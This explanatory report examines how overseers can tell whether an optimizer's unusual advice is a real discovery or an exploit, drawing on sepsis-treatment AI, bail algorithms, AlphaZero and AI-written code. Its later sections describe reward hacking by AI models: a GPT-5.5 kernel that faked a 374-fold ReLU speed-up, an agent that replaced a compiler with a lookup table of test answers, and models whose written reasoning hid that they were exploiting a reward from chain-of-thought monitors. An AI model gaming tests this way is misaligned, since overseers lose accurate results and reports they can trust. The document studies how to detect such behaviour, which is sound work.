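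Trading also differs from medicine because other traders respond to what the algorithm does. Rivals may copy a successful strategy until the profit disappears, or learn to trade against it, whereas a sepsis patient's body doesn't respond differently because a treatment worked on someone else. So an algorithm that stops making money may have found a real pattern that rivals have since eliminated, or it may never have found one.

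The timing of a decline in profit can help show whether the strategy was lucky or rivals are copying a real discovery. If the strategy was just the luckiest of many the firm backtested, its advantage should vanish as soon as it trades on new data. If rivals are copying a real discovery, the strategy should work on new data at first, then earn less as they put more money into the same pattern. The firm can also look for that competition directly, for example by checking whether prices now move before its own orders arrive.

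## How far can the experts' own judgement be trusted?

An expert's objection is only as useful as their judgement is reliable. Researchers have long compared experts' decisions with those of simple formulas, and more recently with those of learning algorithms. Less research has tested whether experts can judge advice that differs from their own practice.

### Formulas and clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared professionals' judgements (clinical prediction) with the results of fixed formulas (mechanical or statistical prediction). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage over experienced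 professionals, and the professionals did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, asked 19 intensive care physicians to treat simulated patients with sepsis. On average, a physician's fluid dose differed from the group's average for the same patient by 217 millilitres per hour. That is close to the maximum dose of 240 millilitres per hour used in the AI Clinician's safety check. So a program that departs from average practice may be no further from it than many doctors are.

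The formulas' record does not show that an optimizer's advice is good. When a formula predicts which patients will relapse, researchers can check the prediction against what happens. But they can't see how an optimizer's recommendation would have turned out if nobody followed it. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to doubt experts' confidence in their forecasts, but not to trust the AI Clinician's estimate for a treatment that only six patients had received.

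### When to override a formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began this line of research, also described when an expert should ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should predict otherwise. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but their effect on cinema visits is obvious.

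Some objections to the AI Clinician are of this kind. For example, the doctors of the man with advanced lung cancer knew he had chosen comfort over aggressive treatment and could explain why that mattered.

Meehl also warned that clinicians tend to see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula that makes yes-or-no predictions is right in 80% of ordinary cases. Among 1,000 cases, 20 are real broken legs, which the formula always gets wrong. A clinician corrects all 20 but also overrides the formula in 80 ordinary cases, fixing 16 errors and introducing 64. The clinician therefore makes 28 more errors than the formula would have made alone.

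An overseer can therefore ask an objecting expert which fact the system lacks and how that fact would change the outcome. An expert who cannot answer may still know something useful. Alur and colleagues' matched-pair test detected that emergency doctors had information the bleeding score lacked, and the doctors did not have to say what it was. But the test needed the records of thousands of patients, so an overseer cannot use it to check a single disagreement.

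### Bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must often decide whether to jail the defendant until trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released. They call this outcome "crime". New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return.

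The researchers estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

These gains are hard to estimate because the records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the records. A judge jails the 40 who behave worryingly in court and releases the rest. If 20% of the released defendants fail to appear, the algorithm will predict the same rate for the jailed ones, when the true figure might be 50%. This is another case of confounding, and it would make the judge's caution look like a mistake.

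Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using the fact that courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm starts with the 90 whom the lenient judges released and chooses another 10 to jail. Because both groups of judges see similar defendants, the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. They know what all 160 people did because all of them were released. But this method cannot test a rule that would release people whom even lenient judges jail.

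The judges may also have had goals that the algorithm's target omits. A judge might care more about violent crime than missed court dates, or want to avoid widening racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that their simulated policies reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The researchers could not check for every goal a judge might have. If a judge releases a high-risk defendant who is the only carer for a young child, the decision counts as a mistake under the algorithm's target. Whether the target or the decision is wrong depends on whether judges should consider a defendant's children when deciding bail.

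A preference for leniency alone is easier to distinguish from poor prediction. If a judge predicts as well as the algorithm but wants to release more people, the two should do equally well when they release the same share of defendants. A judge who does worse at the same release rate is either misjudging risk or pursuing some other goal.

Ashesh Rambachan later estimated, according to Courthouse News, that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may make such mistakes too.

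### Testing for heart attacks

In medicine, it is sometimes possible to see what happens after a doctor decides not to act. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The tests are costly and carry some risk, but a missed heart attack can be fatal.

The researchers trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then used patients' outcomes to judge the cases where doctors had disagreed with it. If doctors tested a patient whom the algorithm rated as low risk, the result showed whether the patient had needed the test. If they did not test a patient whom it rated as high risk, later records showed whether the patient had a heart attack or died. Researchers can't check decisions to jail defendants in the same way, because someone in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

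The doctors made mistakes in both directions. They tested many patients whose risk was predictably low, who did not benefit, and did not test many whose risk was predictably high, who went on to suffer serious harm.

A later heart attack does not prove that a test would have helped, so the researchers also compared shifts. Some emergency teams test more than others, and patients do not choose which team is on duty when they arrive. The comparison supported the same conclusion, because high-risk patients did better if they arrived during shifts that tested more, while low-risk patients gained little.

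Caution alone can't explain this pattern. The table shows how three imaginary doctors might treat patients who would benefit equally from treatment if a test found a problem.

| Patient's true risk | Cautious doctor | Sparing doctor | Doctor who misjudges risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test | No test | Test |
| 3% | Test | No test | No test |
| 10% | Test | No test | Test |
| 20% | Test | Test | No test |

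The first two doctors rank patients in the same order but use different thresholds for testing. Each could be right, depending on how bad it is to miss a heart attack compared with performing an unnecessary test. The third doctor tests the patient at 1% risk but not the patient at 20% risk, which makes no sense however much the doctor fears missing a heart attack.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. An optimizer could improve on doctors by correcting such errors. Its advice would look reckless to them when it advised against testing some patients with chest pain, and overcautious when it recommended tests for others who seemed well.

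### Caution and irreversible harm

An expert can be right to reject an action even if, on average, it is better than doing nothing. Suppose an unfamiliar treatment has a 70% chance of a benefit worth 10 points and a 30% chance of permanent harm worth −20 points. It gains 1 point on average, so a program that must choose between treating now and never treating will treat now. But suppose a test tomorrow will show whether the treatment is safe for this patient, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 points to 9. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 9, or 6.3 points on average.

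A doctor who declines to treat today may therefore share the program's goal and its estimate of the odds. But the doctor has a third option, which is to wait and find out more. The AI Clinician could choose only doses, so it could not order a test.

The case for waiting depends on the harm being permanent. If doctors could stop the treatment at the first sign of trouble and limit the harm to −2, treating today would be worth 6.4 points, slightly more than waiting. The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If no test is coming, a doctor who keeps refusing to treat gets 0 points instead of 1.

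Caution is also a mistake when an expert assumes the familiar choice is safe. Leaving a heart attack untreated can do permanent harm, and so can jailing someone who would have returned to court. An overseer should compare the irreversible harms of both choices and ask what the experts expect to learn by waiting.

### Can doctors recognise bad advice?

An expert who makes imperfect decisions might still be good at spotting dangerous ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports an experiment in which 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. Each physician examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and could question a nurse, played by a researcher. The physician then chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. After seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, the physician could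 revise their doses, and then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. After the physicians decided about one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to change their minds. This persuaded only two physicians, both junior, to accept unsafe advice they had planned to stop.

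These results show that the physicians provided real protection, but a decision to stop a recommendation is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 100 of every 1,000 were unsafe in practice, physicians with the same rates would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 261 safe ones, so about three-quarters of those they stopped would be safe. The other 17 unsafe recommendations would get through.

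The experiment also could not show whether physicians would recognise an improvement on their own practice. The researchers wrote all the recommendations. They defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, chose examples that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and had a panel of intensive care specialists check them. One example was a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

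A physician could have done well in this test just by rejecting unusual doses of vasopressor. Among the 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers recorded, the final vasopressor dose was on average only 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute from the safe recommendation. A typical physician was equally far from the group's average. The gap for unsafe recommendations was 0.30. For fluids, the gaps were similar. The experiment did not include correct advice that was far from normal practice, which is the kind an overseer most needs experts to recognise.

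The researchers call this difficulty the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current care has to recommend things doctors would not have done. Its advice may be better on average but sometimes worse, and doctors may not know when to follow it. The researchers say doctors will need to think critically to tell the better advice from the worse, but the experiment does not show that they can.

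### Did explanations help?

Designers often hope that explanations will help people notice bad advice. The screen in this experiment showed four with each recommendation:

- how much better the program rated its advice than the alternatives
- how it expected the new doses to change the risk of death
- which five facts about the patient mattered most
- which three past cases had influenced it most

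Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to count how often the physicians' gaze rested on each part of the room. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians also did not look much more at the patient's chart or monitor, so there was little sign that they were trying to work out what was wrong.

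The study had only 19 physicians, too few to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. Physicians may also need only a short look to read a number. Still, they rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings of each type did not match how much they looked at it. An overseer should therefore not rely on users' reports that explanations help.

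Some of these explanations could have misled even a careful reader. If a program overestimates the value of a rare treatment, it will repeat that error when it reports that the treatment is much better than the alternatives and will greatly reduce the risk of death. None of the four explanations included the number of past patients who had received the recommended dose. That number would have exposed the weakness in some of the AI Clinician's advice.

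### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another approach is to teach experts the strategy and see whether they understand it. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it had still developed many concepts that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

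They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version might have learned something there late in its training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. They then searched for a direction v in the network's internal activity, using as few components as possible, such that

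v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. A direction that meets this condition represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of, and the researchers treated it as a possible concept. They also looked for concepts that the preferred plan avoids, by reversing the inequality.

Most of these candidates were not useful, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero, as a student, on positions that illustrated a concept and tested whether it chose the same moves as its teacher in new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

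Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
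| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had only four players and no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves rather than the particular concepts, though the researchers think players this experienced are less likely to be influenced in that way. A group that studied equally strange but unrelated positions would help separate these explanations.

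The experiment counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how well people learned to agree with the program. AlphaZero's strength at chess is a good reason to think that agreeing with it usually means playing well. But if researchers taught doctors to predict the AI Clinician's doses, a higher score would not show that the doses were good.

### Is a teachable strategy more likely to be sound?

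Exploits can be easy to teach. Anyone can learn that a tidying robot scores well by pushing mugs under the sofa, or that a car raises the average speed on the highway by stopping on the on-ramp. So an expert's ability to learn a strategy is not in itself evidence that the strategy is an insight.

Teaching is better evidence when it gives experts a reason they can check for themselves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten a piece, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around the opponent's king, so AlphaZero can sacrifice its queen and still get the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A strong player can check this on a board by following the moves with the pawn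 in each place, much as Fan checked AlphaGo's exchange in game 5.

An expert may understand a strategy and still be right not to use it. AlphaZero's plan works because AlphaZero will also find the difficult moves that follow the sacrifice. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, suggests that humans prefer safer moves while AlphaZero accepts slow and complicated wins. For a tired player with little time left, the simpler move may be better.

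The same problem can arise when a doctor follows only part of a program's advice. The AI Clinician estimated each dose's value as if its own policy would also choose every later dose. If doctors follow its first recommendation and then return to their usual practice, that estimate no longer applies, even if it was accurate for the full policy.

A strategy can also be sound without being teachable. Computers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from all possible final positions. In some of these endings, the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves to force checkmate. The calculation proves that the moves win, but nobody has found a short set of principles that would let a person play them.

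Such a strategy would be harder to recognise in medicine. Its benefits would continue in new patients but would depend on many small details of each patient's condition, so any rule simple enough for a doctor to remember would lose most of them. The sepsis trials tested the strategy "give less fluid and start vasopressors earlier". This is a teachable summary of the AI Clinician's advice, but it may leave out whatever was good about that advice.

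Nobody knows how common sound but unteachable strategies are. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint from a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may represent ideas that humans lack, or familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' measurements missed. The 97.6% of AlphaZero's candidate concepts that failed the first filter are similarly ambiguous. Some may have been noise or applied to only one position, but a concept is not necessarily wrong because a weaker program failed to learn it.

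## Which tests separate a discovery from an exploit?

An overseer needs a test that an insight would probably pass and an exploit would probably fail, because neither an expert's objection nor an anomaly detector's alarm shows whether an unusual strategy works. Researchers who study AI-written code have tried many such tests, because they can run a program as often as they like and read every line of it.

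### A 374-fold speed-up

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, language models try to write kernels that give the same output as PyTorch, a standard software library, in less time. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on it.

One problem was to implement ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that seemed to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The benchmark's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. The kernel checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged.

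Zhang and colleagues caught the exploit by multiplying the inputs by −1. A correct ReLU would then return zeros, but this kernel returned the negative numbers. Changing the input's dimensions would not have exposed the exploit, because the kernel ran correct code for any other dimensions.

The general test is to change a detail that should not affect whether a strategy works. The strategy should still work if it is an insight, and fail if it is an exploit that depends on that detail. For example, an overseer could run a sepsis program twice on the same patient's data, changing only the record number. If the advised dose changed, the program would be relying on something other than the patient's condition.

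The test can mislead if the overseer changes the wrong detail or if the detail matters after all. Programmers often write a kernel for one input size because that makes it faster, so a kernel that fails at other sizes isn't necessarily an exploit. Zhang and colleagues kept the input sizes fixed for this reason.

A gain can also disappear because the original comparison was unfair. GPT-5.5's average result fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times under the stricter evaluation. Most of the drop came from turning on a common setting that makes PyTorch faster, and only a small part came from catching exploits.

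Sometimes the size of a gain is enough to raise suspicion. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that returned stored answers. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, investigated a 283-fold speed-up only because it was physically impossible, and found that the kernel had written only 0.3% of its output.

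A smaller exploit in the same study was harder to notice. The kernel seemed to run 1.741 times as fast as standard code, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. It was supposed to turn each row of 393,216 numbers into proportions that add up to 1, but it did this separately for each block of 1,024 numbers, so every row added up to 384. The benchmark accepted errors of up to about 0.01, but the correct proportions averaged only 0.0000025, so even a row of zeros would have passed. Adding up any one row of the output exposes the mistake.

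Faulty tests can hide discoveries too. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in their own work, two of which had concealed real speed-ups. They found four of the ten by running a kernel they knew was good through the whole process. An overseer can use both this check and its counterpart, the negative control, before relying on a test.

### Outcomes the optimizer never saw

A discovery should also score well on a measure of the same goal that wasn't used in training, while an exploit should score worse on that measure because the optimizer wasn't trained to raise it.

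*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 30 large programming tasks. Coding agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. One agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. It instead wrote a program that looked up the expected output of every visible test in a 2,900-line table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

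The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it in favour of the table, which scored higher on the visible tests.

A large gap between visible and hidden scores can come from poorly integrated code rather than an exploit. Agents building a database often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits. They also warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct, because the hidden tests cover only some of its possible uses.

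*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with human review. On 145 clearly specified problems, the agent Claude Code wrote about 70 solutions that passed all the visible tests. Human reviewers judged about seven of them to be hacks or shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. The hidden tests caught four of these, but also failed two legitimate solutions. They missed the other three shortcuts because they had the same gaps as the visible tests.

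The details of a hidden test must also be kept from the AI being tested. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), 16 of 53 apparent speed-ups (30%) failed to carry over to a configuration the AI had not optimized for. But three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration. For one of those tasks, a model wrote a section of code just for that configuration, so the test measured only how well that section ran.

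In medicine, an overseer could check whether a program rewarded for 90-day survival also improves kidney function. But if the kidney data come from the same records as the survival data, they can be biased in the same way. For example, if doctors gave early vasopressors mainly to patients they expected to recover, those patients would probably have healthier kidneys too, even if the drugs didn't help.

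### Changing the reward or the horizon

An overseer can also change part of the reward and retrain the optimizer. If the unusual action is an insight, the optimizer should still choose it after reasonable changes to terms that people are unsure about, but if the action exploits one faulty term, it should disappear after the overseer removes or repairs that term.

Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding tests of combined features to the ones the agents could see. On the database task, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so the original reward had caused much of the problem. But a failed repair doesn't show that the reward was sound. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, perhaps because the agent struggled to satisfy so many tests at once.

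In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues changed the reward of a sepsis treatment program. The original reward was the change in a patient's predicted risk of death over the next hour, and the program recommended the highest range of fluid doses about 13% of the time, compared with 10% for doctors. When they instead rewarded mainly how long patients survived, the program's figure rose to 40%. The longer-term rewards also made the advice vary more between training runs, so the extra fluid could reflect either a real long-term benefit or a less reliable estimate.

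Changing the horizon has the same ambiguity. Shortening it removed the camera-blocking exploit in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, but it would also remove a real discovery whose benefits come late. In the two-step example, the odd action disappears once the discount factor falls below 0.7, whether or not the sensor is correct. The overseer can use the test to find which future reward the action depends on, then check whether that reward is real.

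### Retraining with other seeds, states and time steps

Good advice should depend little on design choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, and the way the program summarizes a patient's history. If the advice changes with these choices, it probably reflects an estimation error.

Lu and colleagues tested this on records of 7,956 sepsis patients, changing one part of their program at a time. The table shows how often each version recommended a vasopressor and how often doctors gave one.

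| Version of the program | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with one-hour steps | 60% | 16% |
| Five different random seeds | 52% to 73% | 16% |
| Another type of network to summarize the patient's history | 77% | 16% |
| Past treatment left out of the patient's description | 100% | 16% |
| Four-hour steps | 71% | 26% |

Doctors' figure is higher with four-hour steps because a longer step is more likely to include some use of the drug.

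Leaving out past treatment had the largest effect. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot of fluid or vasopressor, and such patients tend to do worse. A program without a record of earlier doses will therefore associate holding back with poor results and recommend more treatment.

The exact advice varied between versions of the program, but every version recommended vasopressors much more often than doctors gave them. All the versions learned from the same records, so their agreement could reflect a shared mistake rather than an insight. For patients with milder organ failure, the program was five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend a vasopressor, yet it rarely recommended the highest doses for the sickest patients. Lu and colleagues suspect that it had not properly accounted for how ill patients were.

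Retraining is better at detecting chance errors than at separating insights from exploits. If a sensor always misreads a loss as a gain, every training run may find the same exploit. Retraining can also miss an insight that is hard to find. AlphaGo could easily have missed Move 37, and a retrained version's failure to find it would not have made it a bad move.

Sun and Tang (2025) studied time steps more closely in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Using records of 18,377 intensive care stays, they trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours and tested them all on the same patients.

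During training, the program could choose only treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give. Sun and Tang estimated that likelihood in two ways, from similar past cases and with a neural network. The table shows results on data divided into one-hour steps. Each score is the estimated percentage of patients who survive, and the doctors scored 94.1.

| Policy's time step | Similar cases: score (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Neural network: score (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
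|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 95.7 (94.2–96.8) | 160 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 93.8 (90.8–97.0) | 68 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 90.6 (87.4–95.2) | 30 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 96.4 (93.8–98.9) | 16 |

The ranking of step lengths depends on the method. Four-hour steps scored highest with one method and lowest with the other, while eight-hour steps did the opposite. The effective sample sizes are also small for a test set of about 2,750 stays.

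Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one- and two-hour steps, trained using similar cases, were the most stable and generally performed best. The evidence that they beat doctors is weak, because the 95% interval included the doctors' score in 15 of the 16 combinations of policy and test data that Sun and Tang compared for the similar-cases method.

Lu and colleagues likewise found that their five random seeds gave noticeably different advice with similar estimated values. When this happens, an overseer can't use the estimates to choose between versions. Lu and colleagues suggest finding the parts of the advice that many versions agree on, then asking experts to examine them and estimating their effects with more stable methods.

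### Reading predicted courses with an expert

Some programs, including the AI Clinician, learn a model of how patients change, which researchers can use to simulate the recovery the program predicts. Each step of that recovery should be medically possible if the program's advice is an insight, but an expert may find an impossible step if the predicted benefit comes from an error.

Ji and colleagues developed this test, called trajectory inspection, and applied it to the AI Clinician. They searched for aggressive advice that doctors had followed at most 1% of the time, which led them to the patient recovering from heart surgery. They also looked for patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their real ones, then compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes.

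The man with advanced lung cancer was one patient whose simulated outcome was far too good. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulations, and in two his stay ended after only four hours. Neither fluids nor vasopressors treat a tumour, so an expert can reject this prediction without knowing the best dose.

Ji and colleagues then reran the model with the doctors' usual treatment in place of the program's advice to find out why the simulated stays were so short. The stays were still too short, so the error came from the model of how patients change, not only from the program's advice. The researchers traced it partly to how the developers had cut off unfinished records.

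The test can mislead because researchers select extreme cases, which may not be typical. Ji and colleagues therefore checked the problems they found across the whole dataset. An expert may also reject a real but unfamiliar effect, or accept a plausible but false explanation. It is better to ask whether a step is impossible than whether a dose is unusual, since an insight may well involve an unusual dose.

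### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer might hope to learn from this reasoning why an insight works or what shortcut an exploit uses.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested three models on three tasks. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes writing three times as many words, while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. Across the tasks, the models exploited the reward 87% of the time on average. A second model that monitored the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases.

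Nobody had trained the models to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for, even as training changes their behaviour. To improve the monitoring, the researchers gave another language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They then added this description to the training prompts. The models began to mention the flawed reward, and a measure of how well the monitor worked rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on how they calculated it.

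Monitors detect hacks better when they read what a model did as well as its reasoning. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best monitor gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example 96% of the time. In a separate comparison of 800 examples, the same monitor scored 98% with the full record, 95% without the reasoning, and only 65% with the reasoning alone, so most of the useful evidence was in the actions and output.

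Detection was worse on long sessions in which an agent used software tools. The four strongest monitors tested on all the datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these sessions than on other examples. Quan and colleagues caution that the sessions also differed in other ways, such as the types of hack they contained. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports that models have more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of a task than hacks visible in the form of the code.

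Reading finished code can catch exploits that other tests miss. After Zhang and colleagues applied their stricter tests, 453 kernels still seemed faster than PyTorch. Two language models read the code and agreed that six were suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed four of these as exploits. In the *EvilGenie* study, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the clearly specified problems and had no known misses. But the study had only 12 confirmed cases in total, and people did not review most of the solutions that passed the automated checks.

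### The tests compared

| Test | If it is an insight | If it is an exploit | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score an outcome not used in training | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or becomes a loss | The new outcome has the same flaw, or an honest attempt fails to generalize |
| Change a reward term or the horizon | The action survives reasonable changes | The action disappears when the faulty term does | A short horizon also removes real long-term gains |
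| Change a detail that should not matter | The strategy still works | The strategy fails | The exploit depends on another detail, or the detail does matter |
| Retrain with other seeds, states or time steps | Most versions give similar advice | The advice may change, but a consistent flaw can reproduce it | All versions share an error, or few runs find a real insight |
| Read predicted courses with an expert | Every step is possible | The gain depends on an impossible step | The expert rejects an unfamiliar effect or accepts a false story |
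| Read the model's reasoning | The reasoning explains the gain | The reasoning mentions the shortcut | The reasoning discusses the stated task while the output exploits the reward |

### Combining tests

Suppose 20 of 100 deviations are insights and 80 are exploits, and a test passes 90% of the insights and 30% of the exploits. Then 18 insights and 24 exploits pass. An overseer who knows only that a deviation passed should give it an 18 in 42 chance, or about 43%, of being an insight.

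A second test with the same pass rates leaves about 16.2 insights and 7.2 exploits, which raises the confidence to 69%. A third raises it to 87%. But each test also rejects some insights, and three tests together reject more than five of the original 20.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so an exploit that passes one is no more likely than other exploits to pass the next. Suppose instead that 12 of the 24 exploits passed the first test because of a flaw that the second test shares. Those 12 will pass again, along with about 3.6 of the other 12, so the second pass raises the confidence to only 51%. If the second test passes exactly the same cases as the first, the confidence stays at 43%.

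An overseer learns more by combining tests that could go wrong for different reasons, such as a check of kidney function and an expert's reading of simulated recoveries. Testing the false ReLU kernel on ten more sets of positive inputs would have added no evidence that it was correct. Retraining a sepsis program on the same records and then scoring another outcome from those records may repeat the same confounding.

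Some tests are also much more informative when a deviation fails than when it passes. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning flags 18% of exploits, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, and never flags an insight. A flag would then prove that a deviation was an exploit, but the absence of a flag would raise the overseer's confidence that the deviation was an insight only from 20% to 23%.

The confidence a test gives also depends on the share of deviations that were insights to begin with. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, about 70% of the apparent speed-ups carried over to the hidden configuration. If 70 of 100 deviations were insights, passing the original test once would give 88% confidence that a deviation is an insight, instead of 43%. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, automated checks rejected 14.5% of submissions as exploits. Neither figure shows how often a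 sepsis program's unusual advice is sound, so an overseer in medicine should repeat the calculation with several starting shares.

### A staged trial

If a deviation passes these tests, an overseer can try it in practice, starting where mistakes will do the least harm. A sepsis program could start in a shadow mode like the one planned for the AI Clinician, with its advice hidden from the treating doctors while specialists check it for danger. Next, the doctors could see the advice but remain free to reject it. A small randomized trial could follow, and then a larger one if the results justified it.

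The size of the trial depends on the size of the claimed benefit. If mortality is p₁ with usual treatment and p₂ with the program, the usual approximation for the number of patients in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Fall in mortality | Patients needed in each group |
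|---|---|
| 22% to 8%, as the AI Clinician's original scores implied | About 100 |
| 22% to 15% | About 480 |
| 41% to 36%, as the OVISS records suggested | About 1,500 |
| 16% to 14% | About 5,000 |

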